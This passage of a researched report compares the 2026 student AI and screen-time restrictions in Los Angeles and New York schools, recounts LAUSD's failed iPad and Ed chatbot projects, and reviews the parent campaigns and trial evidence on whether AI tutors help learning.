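The block applies in every grade, on laptops and tablets. On the district's Chromebooks, a web filter called Lightspeed stops students from opening any site or app it classifies as an AI tool, and the district uses a comparable program on tablets. On 2 September, officials announced no exceptions like New York's for career courses and pilot programs.

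Blume, Dale and K-12 Dive also don't mention an exception for disabled students. The screen-time policy has one, but extra screen time does little to help if the filter blocks the program a student needs. If an IEP or 504 plan requires a tool that uses generative AI, the district would still have a legal duty to provide it.

The district has no policy on what students do with AI on their own devices. A student who cannot open ChatGPT on a school Chromebook can use it for the same homework on a phone. The district keeps some control only while the student is signed in to a school account. Dale reports that the filter then still blocks AI on the personal device, while Blume quotes officials as saying only that they can track the activity.

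Teachers may still use AI on district devices. Ortiz Franklin also hoped for uses of AI outside the classroom, such as an app to help parents understand the district's budget.

### How many students it affects

Published figures for the district's enrollment range from about 378,000 students to more than 500,000. Dale's estimate of 378,000 is the most useful here because it refers to the students the AI block covers. In reports on the screen-time policy, LAist gave a figure of more than 400,000 and PBS News Hour's *Why school districts are limiting screen time for students* (2026) gave roughly 400,000, which may be rounded or based on an earlier year. Totals above 500,000 probably include students at independent charter schools, which receive public money but have their own boards and usually manage their own computers.

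The old rule already excluded children under 13, so the moratorium took away permission from far fewer than 378,000 students. If enrolment is spread evenly from kindergarten to twelfth grade, about 145,000 students are in eighth grade or above, and the old rule set conditions even for them. For younger children, the moratorium replaced a rule they had agreed to follow with a technical block. The change therefore mainly affected teenagers in Los Angeles and younger children in New York.

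### The committee's work since September

After its first meeting, the committee was scheduled to meet on 21 October and 9 December 2026, and on 20 January, 3 March and 7 April 2027. It is due to give the board its recommendations by the end of the school year. Gonez wants the full board to be able to vote on them in 2027, according to The LA Local.

In mid-November the district announced that it would survey parents, students and staff about how schools should use AI, as Yu (2026), in *LAUSD wants to hear from parents*, reported. So more than two months after the block became public, the district was still gathering opinions on what should replace it. It was also reviewing Google's plan to make schools accept AI if they want to keep using its search engine, according to Yu (2026), in *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?*

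A survey can show what families want and what worries teachers, but not whether AI improves learning, which is a question in the district's presentation. The moratorium makes that question harder to study in Los Angeles because no class can try a tool with students this year. The committee will have to rely on what schools learned before the block and on research from elsewhere.

### The two cities compared

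Los Angeles has the stricter rule on AI, because it blocks high school students as well. Which city is stricter on screen time depends on the grade. New York allows second-graders no individual screen time, while Los Angeles allows them 20 minutes a day. Third-graders get less time in Los Angeles, and only Los Angeles limits high school students. For middle school, New York recommends a lower limit, 225 minutes over a five-day week compared with 360 in Los Angeles. However, New York counts only time in class, while the Los Angeles limit includes homework.

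The cities also differed in who was responsible for the decisions. In New York, the mayor and his chancellor announced both policies and answered for them together. In Los Angeles, voters can hold board members responsible for the screen limits, but unelected officials imposed the AI block.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Grades under the AI moratorium | 2-K to 8th; in high school, students may use AI only in career courses and five pilots | All grades |
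| Students under the moratorium | Nearly 600,000 | About 378,000 |
| Where the AI rules apply | Software that students use in school; personal devices at home are outside the policy | District laptops and tablets, and district accounts to some extent; no policy on other use of personal devices |
| Individual screen time, elementary school | None through 2nd grade; recommended maximum of 30 minutes a day in grades 3–5 | None through 1st grade; 20 minutes a day in grades 2–3 and 30 in grades 4–5 |
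| Individual screen time, middle school | Recommended maximum of 45 minutes a day | 60 minutes a week per subject, 360 in all |
| Individual screen time, high school | No limit | 90 minutes a week per subject, 600 in all |
| Exceptions to the AI rules | Assistive technology; other necessary tools for disabled students and English learners | None announced on 2 September |
| Exceptions to the screen limits | Tests, remote days, assistive technology, and centrally approved e-books, coding, robotics and simulations | Required tests, Virtual Academy, disability needs, computer-based subjects and virtual textbooks |
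| Who decided | Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels | School board on screens; senior administrators on AI |
| Start | 10 September 2026 | AI block in place by 2 September 2026; screen limits in August, November and January |
| Review | Coalition's recommendations due in April 2027 | AI committee's recommendations due by the end of the 2026–27 school year; board reviews screen limits at least once a year |

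## What happened to Los Angeles's earlier technology projects?

Los Angeles Unified had tried twice in the previous 13 years to lead the country in classroom technology. In 2013 it set out to buy an iPad for every student, and in 2024 it launched a chatbot called Ed. Both projects failed, and each time the FBI investigated the district's dealings with suppliers.

### An iPad for every student

The school board approved the first iPad purchase in June 2013, under Superintendent John Deasy. The district planned to buy 650,000 tablets, enough for every student, teacher and administrator, with lessons from the publisher Pearson already installed. The full programme would have cost $1.3 billion. MacRumors' *L.A. School District Officially Ends $1.3 Billion iPad Initiative* (2014) breaks this down into $500 million for the iPads and lessons and $800 million for staff, better internet connections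 and other expenses.

The tablets reached schools slowly, and teachers lacked training in using them, according to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026). The research organisation AIR studied the rollout and found that use of the Pearson lessons was "generally low", EdSurge reported in *LA Unified Close to $6M Settlement With Apple and Pearson* (2015).

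The purchasing process caused more trouble. Emails released in August 2014 showed that Deasy and his deputy, Jaime Aquino, had discussed the project with senior Apple and Pearson executives long before the bidding. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Deasy canceled iPad program after records showed ties to vendors* (2014), the relationship began two years earlier. Such contact can give a company an unfair advantage if officials then write the requirements around its product. Deasy denied wrongdoing, but he stopped buying under the contract in August and resigned in October.

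In December FBI agents took 20 boxes of documents from the district. Deasy's successor, Ramon Cortines, cancelled the contract the next day and later gave up the goal of a tablet for everyone. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that federal prosecutors decided in February 2017 not to charge anyone and did not explain why.

The district never bought most of the iPads it had planned to buy. *L.A. Demands Refund for iPad-Based Curricula* (Molnar, 2015) reported that by April 2015 the district had paid Apple almost $73.7 million for 120,400 iPads. That was less than a fifth of the planned number, at about $610 each. The district demanded a refund for lessons it could not use, and Pearson agreed in October 2015 to pay $6.45 million.

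### Pandemic devices and the phone ban

The district eventually gave every child a device when schools closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Federal relief money helped make such programmes nearly universal across the country, according to *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026). Students kept using the devices after classrooms reopened, and Melvoin objected to this in April 2026.

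The board had already voted in 2024 to ban students from using phones during the entire school day, a few months before California passed a law on school phone use for all its districts. By April 2026 at least 37 states required some restriction on phones in school.

Banning phones was easier than later limiting laptops. Few lessons depend on students' own phones, so teachers lose little when students put them away. The district had bought the laptops itself, and many teachers had built their lessons around them.

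### What Ed was meant to do

Alberto Carvalho, who became superintendent in February 2022 after running Miami's schools for 14 years, introduced Ed on 20 March 2024. He called it a "personal assistant" for students.

Ed combined a website and a chatbot. The website brought together a student's records, assignments, grades and mental health referrals, so a family could see them with one login. The chatbot was supposed to answer questions about this information, such as what grade a child had in maths. Carvalho said it would speak 100 languages. According to LAist, it could also wake students up, tell them what was for lunch and show them where their school bus was.

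The district also wanted Ed to help with learning, by analysing the records the district already held and directing each student to suitable work. In Carvalho's example, a girl named Maria would learn from Ed that she was falling behind in reading and could click a link for help.

The chatbot could do much less than this. A district official, Tony Aguilar, acknowledged that it answered only questions it recognised and might otherwise tell a student to ask a teacher, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024). Students who tried it at the launch got what the newspaper called "rather boilerplate but potentially helpful answers".

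AllHere, the Boston start-up that built Ed, had little experience with this kind of work. Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former teacher, founded the company in 2016. Before Ed, its main product was a system that texted parents to reduce absences. Its contract with Los Angeles was worth up to $6 million over five years.

### How Ed collapsed

AllHere ran out of money and furloughed most of its employees on 14 June 2024. The district switched off the chatbot the same day, less than three months after its launch. It had paid the company about $3 million. Families could still look up grades and assignments on the website, which stayed online.

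Few students seem to have used Ed. The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024) reported that a district spokesperson refused to answer questions about how well it had worked. In November, the Los Angeles Times' *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud* (2024) reported that Ed was unavailable at most schools and that it was hard to find anyone who had used it since the launch. The project therefore provided almost no evidence on whether such a chatbot helps students.

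Aguilar said the district did not know of any problem before 14 June. Chris Whiteley, a senior software engineer AllHere laid off in April, disputes this. In *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024), he says he had warned the district, its inspector general and state officials about how Ed handled student data, and that nobody replied.

Whiteley alleged that the software added students' personal information to every request, even when the question had nothing to do with it. A student who typed only "Hello" could get back their grades and progress towards graduation. He also said the software sent seven out of eight requests to servers abroad and unnecessarily shared personal data with other companies.

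The district replied that its contract barred AllHere from storing student data outside the United States without written consent. This did not fully answer Whiteley, since a server can process a request without storing it. However, Aguilar said what Whiteley described would break the contract. Keierleber (2024) reported in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* that the district's inspector general opened an inquiry in July 2024 and interviewed Whiteley. His claims remain allegations.

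Carvalho promised a task force that month to find out what had gone wrong, and expected its work to take about three months. Education Week (2026) reported in March that there had been no public announcements about the task force since.

### The charges against AllHere's founder

Federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment on 19 November 2024 charging Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. She was arrested that day in North Carolina. The alleged victims are AllHere's investors, not the school district.

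Prosecutors say that in 2021 AllHere's chief executive told potential investors the company had made about $3.7 million in revenue the year before, when it had made about $11,000. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York also says in *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* that she named New York City's education department as a customer, although AllHere had no contract with it. She allegedly raised nearly $10 million through such claims and spent part of it on her wedding and a house. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and the identity theft charge carries a mandatory two years.

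Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty on 3 December 2024, according to *Woman Charged With AI Education Firm Fraud Spending on Wedding* (Lee, 2024). In April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case (Law360, *USA v. Smith-Grffin*). It was apparently still unresolved in June 2026, when NBC News' *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns, months after FBI raid* (2026) described it as ongoing.

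If the allegations are true, the district might have missed the fraud even with careful checks, because investors with a direct interest in AllHere's accounts missed it for years. The company's inexperience was easier to see. Stephen Aguilar, who studies generative AI at the University of Southern California and is not related to Tony Aguilar, said the district should have looked more closely and was ultimately responsible.

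### Why Carvalho left

Carvalho kept his job for almost two years after Ed failed. The board unanimously approved a new four-year contract for him in September 2025, when it already knew about the chatbot's failure and the charges against Smith-Griffin.

On 25 February 2026, FBI agents searched Carvalho's home and office, as well as the Florida home of Debra Kerr, an education sales consultant who had known him for years. Kerr had said during AllHere's bankruptcy that the company owed her a $630,000 commission for helping close the Los Angeles deal. Two days after the searches, the board voted unanimously to put Carvalho on paid leave. It made Andrés Chait, the district's chief of school operations, acting superintendent.

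Carvalho resigned on 21 June. He wrote in his letter that schools had to stay focused on students and learning "without distraction", and he did not mention the FBI. Leaders of the district's two largest unions had called for his replacement the week before, according to Miami Herald's *Carvalho resigns as LAUSD superintendent amid federal investigation* (2026). The board kept Chait as acting superintendent while it chose a permanent one.

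The FBI has not said what it is investigating. Unnamed law enforcement sources told the Los Angeles Times that the inquiry was at least partly about Carvalho's dealings with a contractor involved in the chatbot project. Through his lawyers, Carvalho has denied wrongdoing. PBS NewsHour's *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026) reported that he had also denied being personally involved in choosing AllHere. When he resigned, prosecutors had not charged him or Kerr with a crime.

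### Did these failures lead to the 2026 limits?

Journalists have linked the iPads and Ed to the limits more readily than officials have. Peetz Stephens and colleagues contrast the two projects with the board's "very different tack" on screen time in April 2026, and suggest that the news from Los Angeles could strengthen opposition to ed tech elsewhere. Langreo and Prothero also mention both projects in their report on the April vote. Neither article quotes a Los Angeles official citing Ed or the iPads as a reason for the limits.

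In August 2026, two weeks before the AI moratorium became public, the student newspaper of the University of California, Los Angeles, published an opinion piece that presented Ed as a lesson about priorities (Daily Bruin, *LAUSD’s AI misstep shows what happens when technology comes before students*, 2026).

Officials gave other reasons for the limits. Melvoin told the board in April that the aim was to do "what actually helps students learn best". Administrators tied the AI block to the June vote on screen time. Gonez, the AI committee's chair, spoke of protecting students' health and development while preparing them for life after school. Sandra Martinez Roe, a parent who campaigned for the limits, said that AI was not "properly vetted" and was a poor use of money. She was speaking about AI in general, but both complaints also fit Ed.

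The timing also counts against explaining the 2026 limits simply as a reaction to these failures. After Ed's collapse, the district went ahead with more AI projects (Chapman, 2024, *LA Unified faces criticism after collapse of splashy AI tool “Ed”*), and it continued to let teenagers use approved AI tools until 2026. It had also handed out devices during the pandemic despite the earlier iPad failure. New York, which according to prosecutors never had a contract with AllHere, restricted AI on the same day that the Los Angeles block became public.

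Carvalho's departure may have mattered more than Ed's failure. He had been the district's most prominent advocate of AI for students, and the board passed its first screen-time resolution less than two months after putting him on leave. With him gone, senior administrators could block generative AI without overruling a superintendent who had staked his reputation on it. But parents had already been campaigning against heavy screen use for more than a year, and Chait had been one of Carvalho's senior staff. Nobody has reported what Carvalho would have done about AI in 2026.

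The earlier projects are a stronger argument for one of the board's less noticed demands in April, a public report on every classroom technology contract. The report could show members which companies the district depends on and how much it has paid them.

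## What part did parents play?

Parents had campaigned for a review of technology contracts before the Los Angeles board voted for one. Early in 2026 Schools Beyond Screens, a local group of parents and teachers, started a petition called "Get Big Tech Off Kids' Desks". It asked the district to audit its recent contracts and make sure students' digital tools were "safe, legal and effective". The failure of the Ed chatbot prompted the petition, according to the Star-Telegram's *In backlash against tech in schools, parents are winning rollbacks*. Parents have therefore connected Ed to the 2026 limits more directly than any official has.

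In New York, a coalition of parents, teachers and advocacy groups campaigned for about a year against generative AI itself. The chancellor's first draft policy left most student use to teachers' judgement. He tightened it after the coalition protested.

### Schools Beyond Screens in Los Angeles

*Several states — and the LA public schools — are setting limits* (Carrillo, 2026) traces the group to Lila Byock, who had begun to worry about her 11-year-old son's school iPad. His school once penalised him for not having it in a PE class. Byock says that when she asked why so much of his work was digital, the school told her in effect that it had got the devices during Covid and might as well keep using them. She and other parents formed the group in 2025, and it now has thousands of members around the country.

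Other families complained that their children played games or watched social media videos in class. Fourth-graders who used an AI app to make portraits of Pippi Longstocking, the Swedish storybook heroine, got sexualised images. The district said it had reviewed how classes used the app and worked with the company on stronger content controls. Alisha Mernick, who teaches art education at a state university, helped families at her son's school opt out of i-Ready, a maths and reading program with cartoons and reward points. She feared that it would teach a five-year-old to work only for rewards. i-Ready's maker replied that teachers use similar rewards in class.

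Members began attending school board meetings in December 2025. Chalkbeat's *LAUSD to limit classroom screen time for elementary students* quotes Tanya Ortiz Franklin, a board member who helped write the April resolution, calling them "relentless". The first draft only asked staff to *consider* ending individual devices in the early years. Parents objected to the word "consider", and the board turned the proposal into a firm rule. The parents were pushing people who already partly agreed with them. Ortiz Franklin has two small children and had seen students lose interest in lessons taught on screens. She and Nick Melvoin, the resolution's sponsor, had both read *The Anxious Generation*, a popular book about phones and childhood.

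The group got much of what it wanted in April, including the report on contracts and a review of i-Ready, which Kelly Gonez added at the meeting. Some parents had hoped for more. EdSource reported that one told the board the measure was a "baby-step resolution" with "no teeth" and wanted to keep second-graders off screens as well. In June the board set firm time limits for every grade and created the AI committee.

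The group had less direct influence on the AI block. On 1 September Dale reported that the parents wanted the district to discard its AI policy and stop all student use of AI until there was more research. The next day officials revealed that they had already blocked student use. They tied the block to the June vote on screen time, which the group had campaigned for, so the parents probably helped indirectly.

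### New York's traffic-light draft

New York's campaign began in the autumn of 2025, before the city had a draft policy. The AI Moratorium Coalition (AIM) wanted two years without AI in classrooms. Its petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, was written by the education campaigner Leonie Haimson and went further than the September policy. In it, she asked the city to sign no new contracts for products that use AI and to pause products that students use or that mine their data, including AI built into a curriculum.

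On 24 March 2026 the district released its draft guidance and gave the public 45 days to comment. The guidance used a traffic-light system to sort uses of AI by risk. The examples below come from New York City Public Schools and Chalkbeat.

| Light | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Allowed | Brainstorming lesson plans, scheduling, drafting routine messages |
| Yellow | Allowed with close oversight | Finding trends in student data, translating for bilingual students, adapting materials for disabled students, most use by students themselves |
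| Red | Forbidden | Grading, discipline, counselling, writing special education plans, deciding placements |

Most of the draft was about staff. It did not settle whether students could use AI for homework or use their own chatbot accounts. It also did not distinguish between grades, so teachers of six-year-olds and of 17-year-olds would each have had to work out what "yellow" meant for their class.

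Samuels defended it by saying that young people were already using AI and that the city could not let fear "make us paralyzed", Gothamist reported. Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother of three, disagreed with his approach. She had founded Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces (PACES) because she could not find the information parents needed about AI in schools. Clancy told Chalkbeat that the city should have to reduce AI's harms and also prove that it was better for her children than an ordinary classroom.

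Critics also distrusted how the city wrote the draft. An internal task force wrote it with advice from a council that included people from Google and OpenAI. Haimson says officials repeatedly promised her own AI working group a chance to comment before publication but never gave it one. The district's announcement credited a data privacy working group with helping develop the guidance. Chalkbeat later corrected its story to say the group had advised on earlier privacy policies but not on the wording of the AI guidance.

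### How the city changed course

On 16 April the coalition rallied at City Hall and delivered its petition, which then had nearly 2,000 signatures, to Ailish Brady, senior education adviser to First Deputy Mayor Dean Fuleihan. Many people at the rally were Mamdani's political allies. Touré (2026), in *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools*, reports that one member group had endorsed him for mayor. Another, NYC Kids PAC, had sent him a questionnaire during the campaign. In his answers, he criticised Mayor Adams's "cavalier approach" to AI and promised to set guardrails before any expansion.

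Samuels made his first concession on 27 April, when he withdrew a plan for an AI-focused high school in Lower Manhattan. Parents had objected to its AI theme and selective admissions, and supporters of a middle school in the same building wanted the space.

Two days later, more than 100 people spoke at a meeting of the Panel for Educational Policy, which votes on the district's contracts. The meeting lasted nearly seven hours, until 12:45 a.m., according to City & State (2026). Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC* reported that most speakers opposed any AI in the classroom, although AI was hardly on the agenda. Naveed Hasan, the panel's unofficial technology expert, had supported the AI high school but announced that he now wanted a two-year moratorium. The chair, Greg Faulkner, was worried about a moratorium but admitted that he didn't know enough about the technology.

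The panel's votes that night were more mixed than the speeches. Members rejected a contract with Age of Learning, which makes software for children from pre-kindergarten to second grade. The contract described the AI as an optional feature, according to NYC Public School Parents' *Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product* (2026), a blog post by Haimson. Members approved $500,000 for Kaplan, which had recently added AI to its test preparation products and suffered a data breach affecting 1.4 million people. The panel may have cared as much about the children's age as about the AI when it rejected Age of Learning.

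The coalition met Samuels soon afterwards. On 26 May he said publicly that "we missed the mark" with the draft. He said he had expected fear of the technology but found anger and a lack of trust in institutions, data security and ed tech companies. Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026) reported that he was still speaking mainly of restricting AI for children aged three to five. By September the ban extended to eighth grade.

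On 9 June, 29 of the 51 City Council members wrote to the mayor and chancellor asking for an immediate pause until the city had developed "rigorous guardrails", with an exception for lessons about AI's risks (Class Size Matters, *AI Moratorium Sign On Letter*, 2026). The signers ranged from Alexa Avilés, a democratic socialist, to Joann Ariola, a Republican. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, also signed, although the district had published her friendly statement about the draft in March. The members mentioned the petition for a two-year moratorium but set no fixed length for the pause they requested, though K-12 Dive described their letter as a call for a two-year moratorium.

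At a council hearing later that month, officials struggled to say which AI products schools were using. They also postponed the final guidance after receiving nearly 6,500 comments on the draft. On 6 July Samuels asked principals to stop buying educational software until the guidance was ready, except for legally required services and whatever schools needed in order to open. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) called this the city's most concrete step so far.

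The pause caused schools trouble unrelated to chatbots. Many use software for grades and attendance and have to renew their orders every year. One Manhattan principal said the school had already set its budget and planned extra help for students around programs it might no longer be able to buy.

Hidalgo writes that parents "forced" the September policy. Samuels's account supports this, since he said he changed his position after hearing from them. But the coalition got one year instead of two, and Mayor Mamdani left room for AI in high schools. The coalition met twice with Samuels and never with Mamdani, according to MORE-UFT, a group of teachers in the coalition.

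### Members, money and teachers' unions

AIM is an alliance of about ten existing groups, and parents are only part of it. The groups include Class Size Matters, Climate Families NYC, the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, PACES, racial justice campaigners and two groups from the Democratic Socialists of America. Some people have several roles. Haimson runs Class Size Matters and co-chairs the privacy coalition, and Clancy sits on a Community Education Council, a parent-led body that advises one of the city's local school districts. PACES posted draft resolutions for these councils to adopt, and by June seven councils had called for a two-year moratorium.

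The New York campaign had national help. Clancy worked with Fairplay, a children's advocacy nonprofit in Boston, on a statement calling for a five-year pause on student-facing AI in the US and Canada. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 250 experts and organisations backed the statement, which Fairplay released to coincide with the City Hall rally. Campaigners in the two cities also knew of each other's work. Haimson interviewed the policy director of Schools Beyond Screens for *How parents convinced Los Angeles school board to limit screen time*, an episode of her podcast, Talk Out of School.

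Haimson asked readers of her blog to buy tickets to a dinner in May so that her group could continue its work. It is unclear who else pays for the campaigns. The school technology association led by Keith Krueger defends classroom software, and its sponsors include Amazon, Google, Lenovo and Microsoft.

Teachers did much of the campaigning too. MORE-UFT is an organised faction within the United Federation of Teachers, New York's main teachers' union. The union's president, Michael Mulgrew, was more cautious. In a statement that the district published with the March draft, he called AI a tool "that must be used wisely" and supported guardrails, but did not ask for a moratorium. Randi Weingarten, who leads the national American Federation of Teachers, went further on 27 May and called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools, though she still supported AI for teachers.

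Educators sent 48 per cent of the comments on New York's draft, and parents sent 42 per cent. The city has not given a breakdown of what each group wanted.

### Why they wanted a pause

The campaigners mainly argued that students need practice in thinking. Martina Meijer, an elementary teacher in MORE-UFT, said that students needed strong reading and maths skills and enough confidence in their own opinions to disagree, and that AI provided none of this (Class Size Matters, *Parents, Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall for a Moratorium*, 2026). Shael Polakow-Suransky, a former deputy chancellor, described a Bronx class using an AI tutor to convert fractions into decimals. Many students eventually got the right answers, but few could show that they understood them, and the teacher was too busy fixing technical problems to help.

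On privacy, the petition singled out Amira, a reading program that records children's voices. Council members cited a state audit of the district's data protection and more than 100 data breaches in recent years. Parents in both cities also objected to companies making money from untested products. "Our children are the guinea pigs," said Sandra Martinez Roe of Schools Beyond Screens, who wanted the money spent on nurses, therapists and teaching assistants. On mental health, the petition cited children who had formed romantic attachments to chatbots, and lawsuits over suicides blamed on chatbots. The New York groups also objected to the electricity and water that data centres use.

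These complaints need different remedies. Better contracts and security could resolve much of the privacy complaint, and a ban on companion chatbots addresses some of the worst mental health cases. Neither would help a child who relies on software to do fractions for her. The environmental objection applies equally to teachers using AI to plan lessons, which helps explain why the coalition wanted limits on more than student use.

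### Do other parents agree?

The campaigns were small compared with the districts. New York's petition had just over 4,000 signatures in June, or about one for every 220 students, and some signers were not parents. In Los Angeles, Ortiz Franklin acknowledged that she had heard mostly from better-off families, who have the time to come downtown.

National polls give a wider view, but their results depend heavily on the question asked. The strongest support for the campaigners comes from a July survey of 2,000 parents, reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026). In the survey, 75 per cent supported a policy "to pause the introduction of AI into schools" and 25 per cent opposed it. Among parents of high school students, 72 per cent supported it. The institute campaigns for tighter control of technology, and its published results include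 no category for parents who were unsure. A parent could also support a pause on *introducing* AI without wanting to remove tools already in use.

Other polls found more support for AI in class. EdChoice, which promotes school choice, found in its spring 2026 *End of School Year Survey* that 60 per cent of parents supported it, up five points from the previous November. In the same survey, 53 per cent of district school parents would allow AI help with schoolwork, compared with 77 per cent of private school parents.

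Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) is probably the most careful of these polls, because it drew on a random sample of households and let parents say they did not know. It surveyed 720 parents of 12- to 18-year-olds in December 2025. Of these, 34 per cent expected AI to help their child's education in the long run and 36 per cent expected it to do harm. Parents most often named cheating as their top concern, ahead of privacy and effects on learning. Only 13.5 per cent thought schools should not teach responsible AI use at all. That result is compatible with a moratorium, which still allows lessons about AI.

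Parents share the campaigners' concern about data. In a June 2025 poll by PDK, an educators' association, nearly seven in ten parents opposed schools using AI software to store and analyse students' grades and other personal information (Education Week, 2026).

The campaigners wanted stricter screen limits than most parents did. The National Parents Union, an advocacy group that opposes AI bans, surveyed 1,527 public school parents in late May 2026. Three-quarters wanted a daily limit on screen time, but the same share thought their school's current use was about right (Prothero, 2026, *Parents Don't Hate Ed Tech. They Just Want More Balanced Use*). Only 17 per cent said it was too much, according to the National Parents Union's *Protected, Not Restricted* (2026), and most of those who wanted a limit chose one to three hours a day. New York recommends at most 45 minutes, and Los Angeles allows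 its youngest device users 20 minutes.

School staff seem to have overestimated parents' discontent. Langreo and Prothero reported on a survey of 596 educators, conducted a few months earlier, in which 61 per cent believed that most parents thought schools had too much technology.

Parents who wanted more access had no campaign of similar size in either city, though some spoke up. One grandmother told the Los Angeles board that her family shared one computer. In the National Parents Union poll, 63 per cent of parents wanted their child's school to work in the coming year on teaching students to use AI effectively. Among parents with the highest incomes, 68 per cent called AI skills essential or very important to their child's career, compared with 38 per cent of those with the lowest. The highest-income parents are also the most able to provide AI at home if a school blocks it.

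## Does generative AI help or harm learning?

Chancellor Samuels defended New York's moratorium by saying children learn from getting things wrong and trying again. A large experiment in Turkey supports this claim, at least for teenagers using an ordinary chatbot. They solved more maths problems while they had it, then did worse than their classmates in an exam without it. In other trials, AI tutors raised scores or made no difference.

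The evidence gets thinner as students get younger. Most of the sound experiments involved university students or other adults. A smaller number took place in high schools and only a handful in middle schools, with mixed results. For children below fifth grade, there is almost no evidence.

### How the same tool could do either

Cognitive offloading means passing a mental task to a tool, as a shopper does by writing a list instead of memorising what to buy. This does no harm when the task is not what the person is trying to learn. A tenth-grader can ask a chatbot to alphabetise the sources for a history essay without harming her learning, but if she asks it for the argument, she skips the part of the assignment that would have made her better at history.

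*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review (Fesler, Martinez Claeys et al., 2026), explains the risk through cognitive load theory, which is based on the limits of working memory. AI can spare students wasted effort, such as hunting for a formula in a badly organised textbook, but it can also remove the effort that produces learning. The review also cites research on "desirable difficulties", which found that harder practice can lower performance at the time but help people remember more later. A high practice score, or a student's feeling that a session went well, may therefore be a poor sign of learning.

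The case for AI tutors draws on the same research. A good human tutor sets problems slightly beyond what a student can do alone, gives a hint when the student is stuck, and helps less as the student improves. Developers can instruct a chatbot to do the same. If a student rewrites 3(*x* + 2) = 15 as 3*x* + 2 = 15, the chatbot might ask what the 3 multiplies instead of supplying the answer. Withholding the solution is not always best, though. Fesler and colleagues note that worked examples help beginners but can stop helping, or even hinder learning, once students know more.

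To find out which of these happened, researchers have to take the AI away and test everyone without it.

### What an effect size means

Researchers often report results as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. If one group averages 60 marks in a maths test and a group that used an AI tutor averages 63, with a standard deviation of 15, the effect size is 3 divided by 15, or 0.2. That gain would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 58 per cent of it. Effect sizes let researchers compare tests marked on different scales, but they do not show whether a gain lasted.

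### The Turkish trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. The trial took place in autumn 2023 in about 50 ninth- to eleventh-grade classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the semester's maths.

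In each session, students reviewed material they had already been taught, solved practice problems, then took an exam alone without notes, textbook or AI. The help they had during practice was randomly assigned. The control group had only their notes and textbook. A second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but followed instructions written with teachers' input and gave hints without revealing the answer.

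GPT Base students scored 48 per cent higher than the control group in practice and 17 per cent lower in the exam. GPT Tutor students scored 127 per cent higher than the control group in practice and about the same in the exam. The table shows these differences as marks, assuming for illustration that the control group averaged 30 out of 100 in both.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
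|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 30 | 30 |
| GPT Base | 44 | 25 |
| GPT Tutor | 68 | About 30 |

Students who used GPT Base scored much higher in practice, but many had asked it for solutions and copied them, so their marks partly measured the chatbot's maths. Students in the control group got fewer practice problems right but did all the work themselves, which prepared them better for the exam. GPT Tutor students more often attempted an answer or asked for help with it. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, also reports that students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned any less.

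The guardrails in GPT Tutor removed nearly all of the harm, but students who used it did no better on the exam than the control group, even though they had scored more than twice as high in practice. A school that judged such a tutor by its practice results would have overestimated its effect on exam scores. The trial cannot show what a year of chatbot use does to a student, because it took place at one school, included few AI sessions, and gave each exam directly after practice.

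### Are hints better than answers?

The Turkish trial made an AI tutor that withholds answers look like the safer choice, and in March 2026 Fesler and colleagues concluded that tools with such guardrails showed more promise than general chatbots. Walker, Fesler and colleagues were less certain when they updated the review eight months later. They added papers published up to June 2026, which brought the total to 52, including 42 on tools that students use.

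One of the new trials, by Cao and colleagues, suggests the opposite. It gave 199 US college students feedback from GPT-5. Some got the correct answer and an explanation immediately, while others first got encouragement and hints. Those who got the answer immediately scored higher on a later test. But the researchers recruited the students through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. These participants had less reason to copy an answer and move on than a ninth-grader with homework due in the morning.

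Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help may matter more than whether it comes as a hint. Teachers supplied guidance for GPT Tutor, while the AI generated its own in the trial by Cao and colleagues. Their explanation is plausible, but the two trials also differed in student age, subject, country and AI model.

A guardrail can also change from one month to the next. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free lessons online, runs an AI tutor called Khanmigo. In *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), Khanmigo's developers report that rewriting some of its instructions made it give away the final answer about 85 per cent less often. Khanmigo was already supposed to withhold answers before the change. A school that buys a tutor "with guardrails" therefore needs to know how often those guardrails fail in the current version.

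Students are poor judges of what helps them learn. Kreijkes and colleagues, whose trial is in both Stanford reviews, asked 344 students aged 14 and 15 in England to study two passages of text. Some used a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, some took notes, and some did both. Both groups that took notes understood and remembered more than students who used only the chatbot, yet students preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. The chatbot did no obvious harm when students also took notes, which suggests that students who used it alone learned less because it replaced note-taking.

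### Essays written with AI

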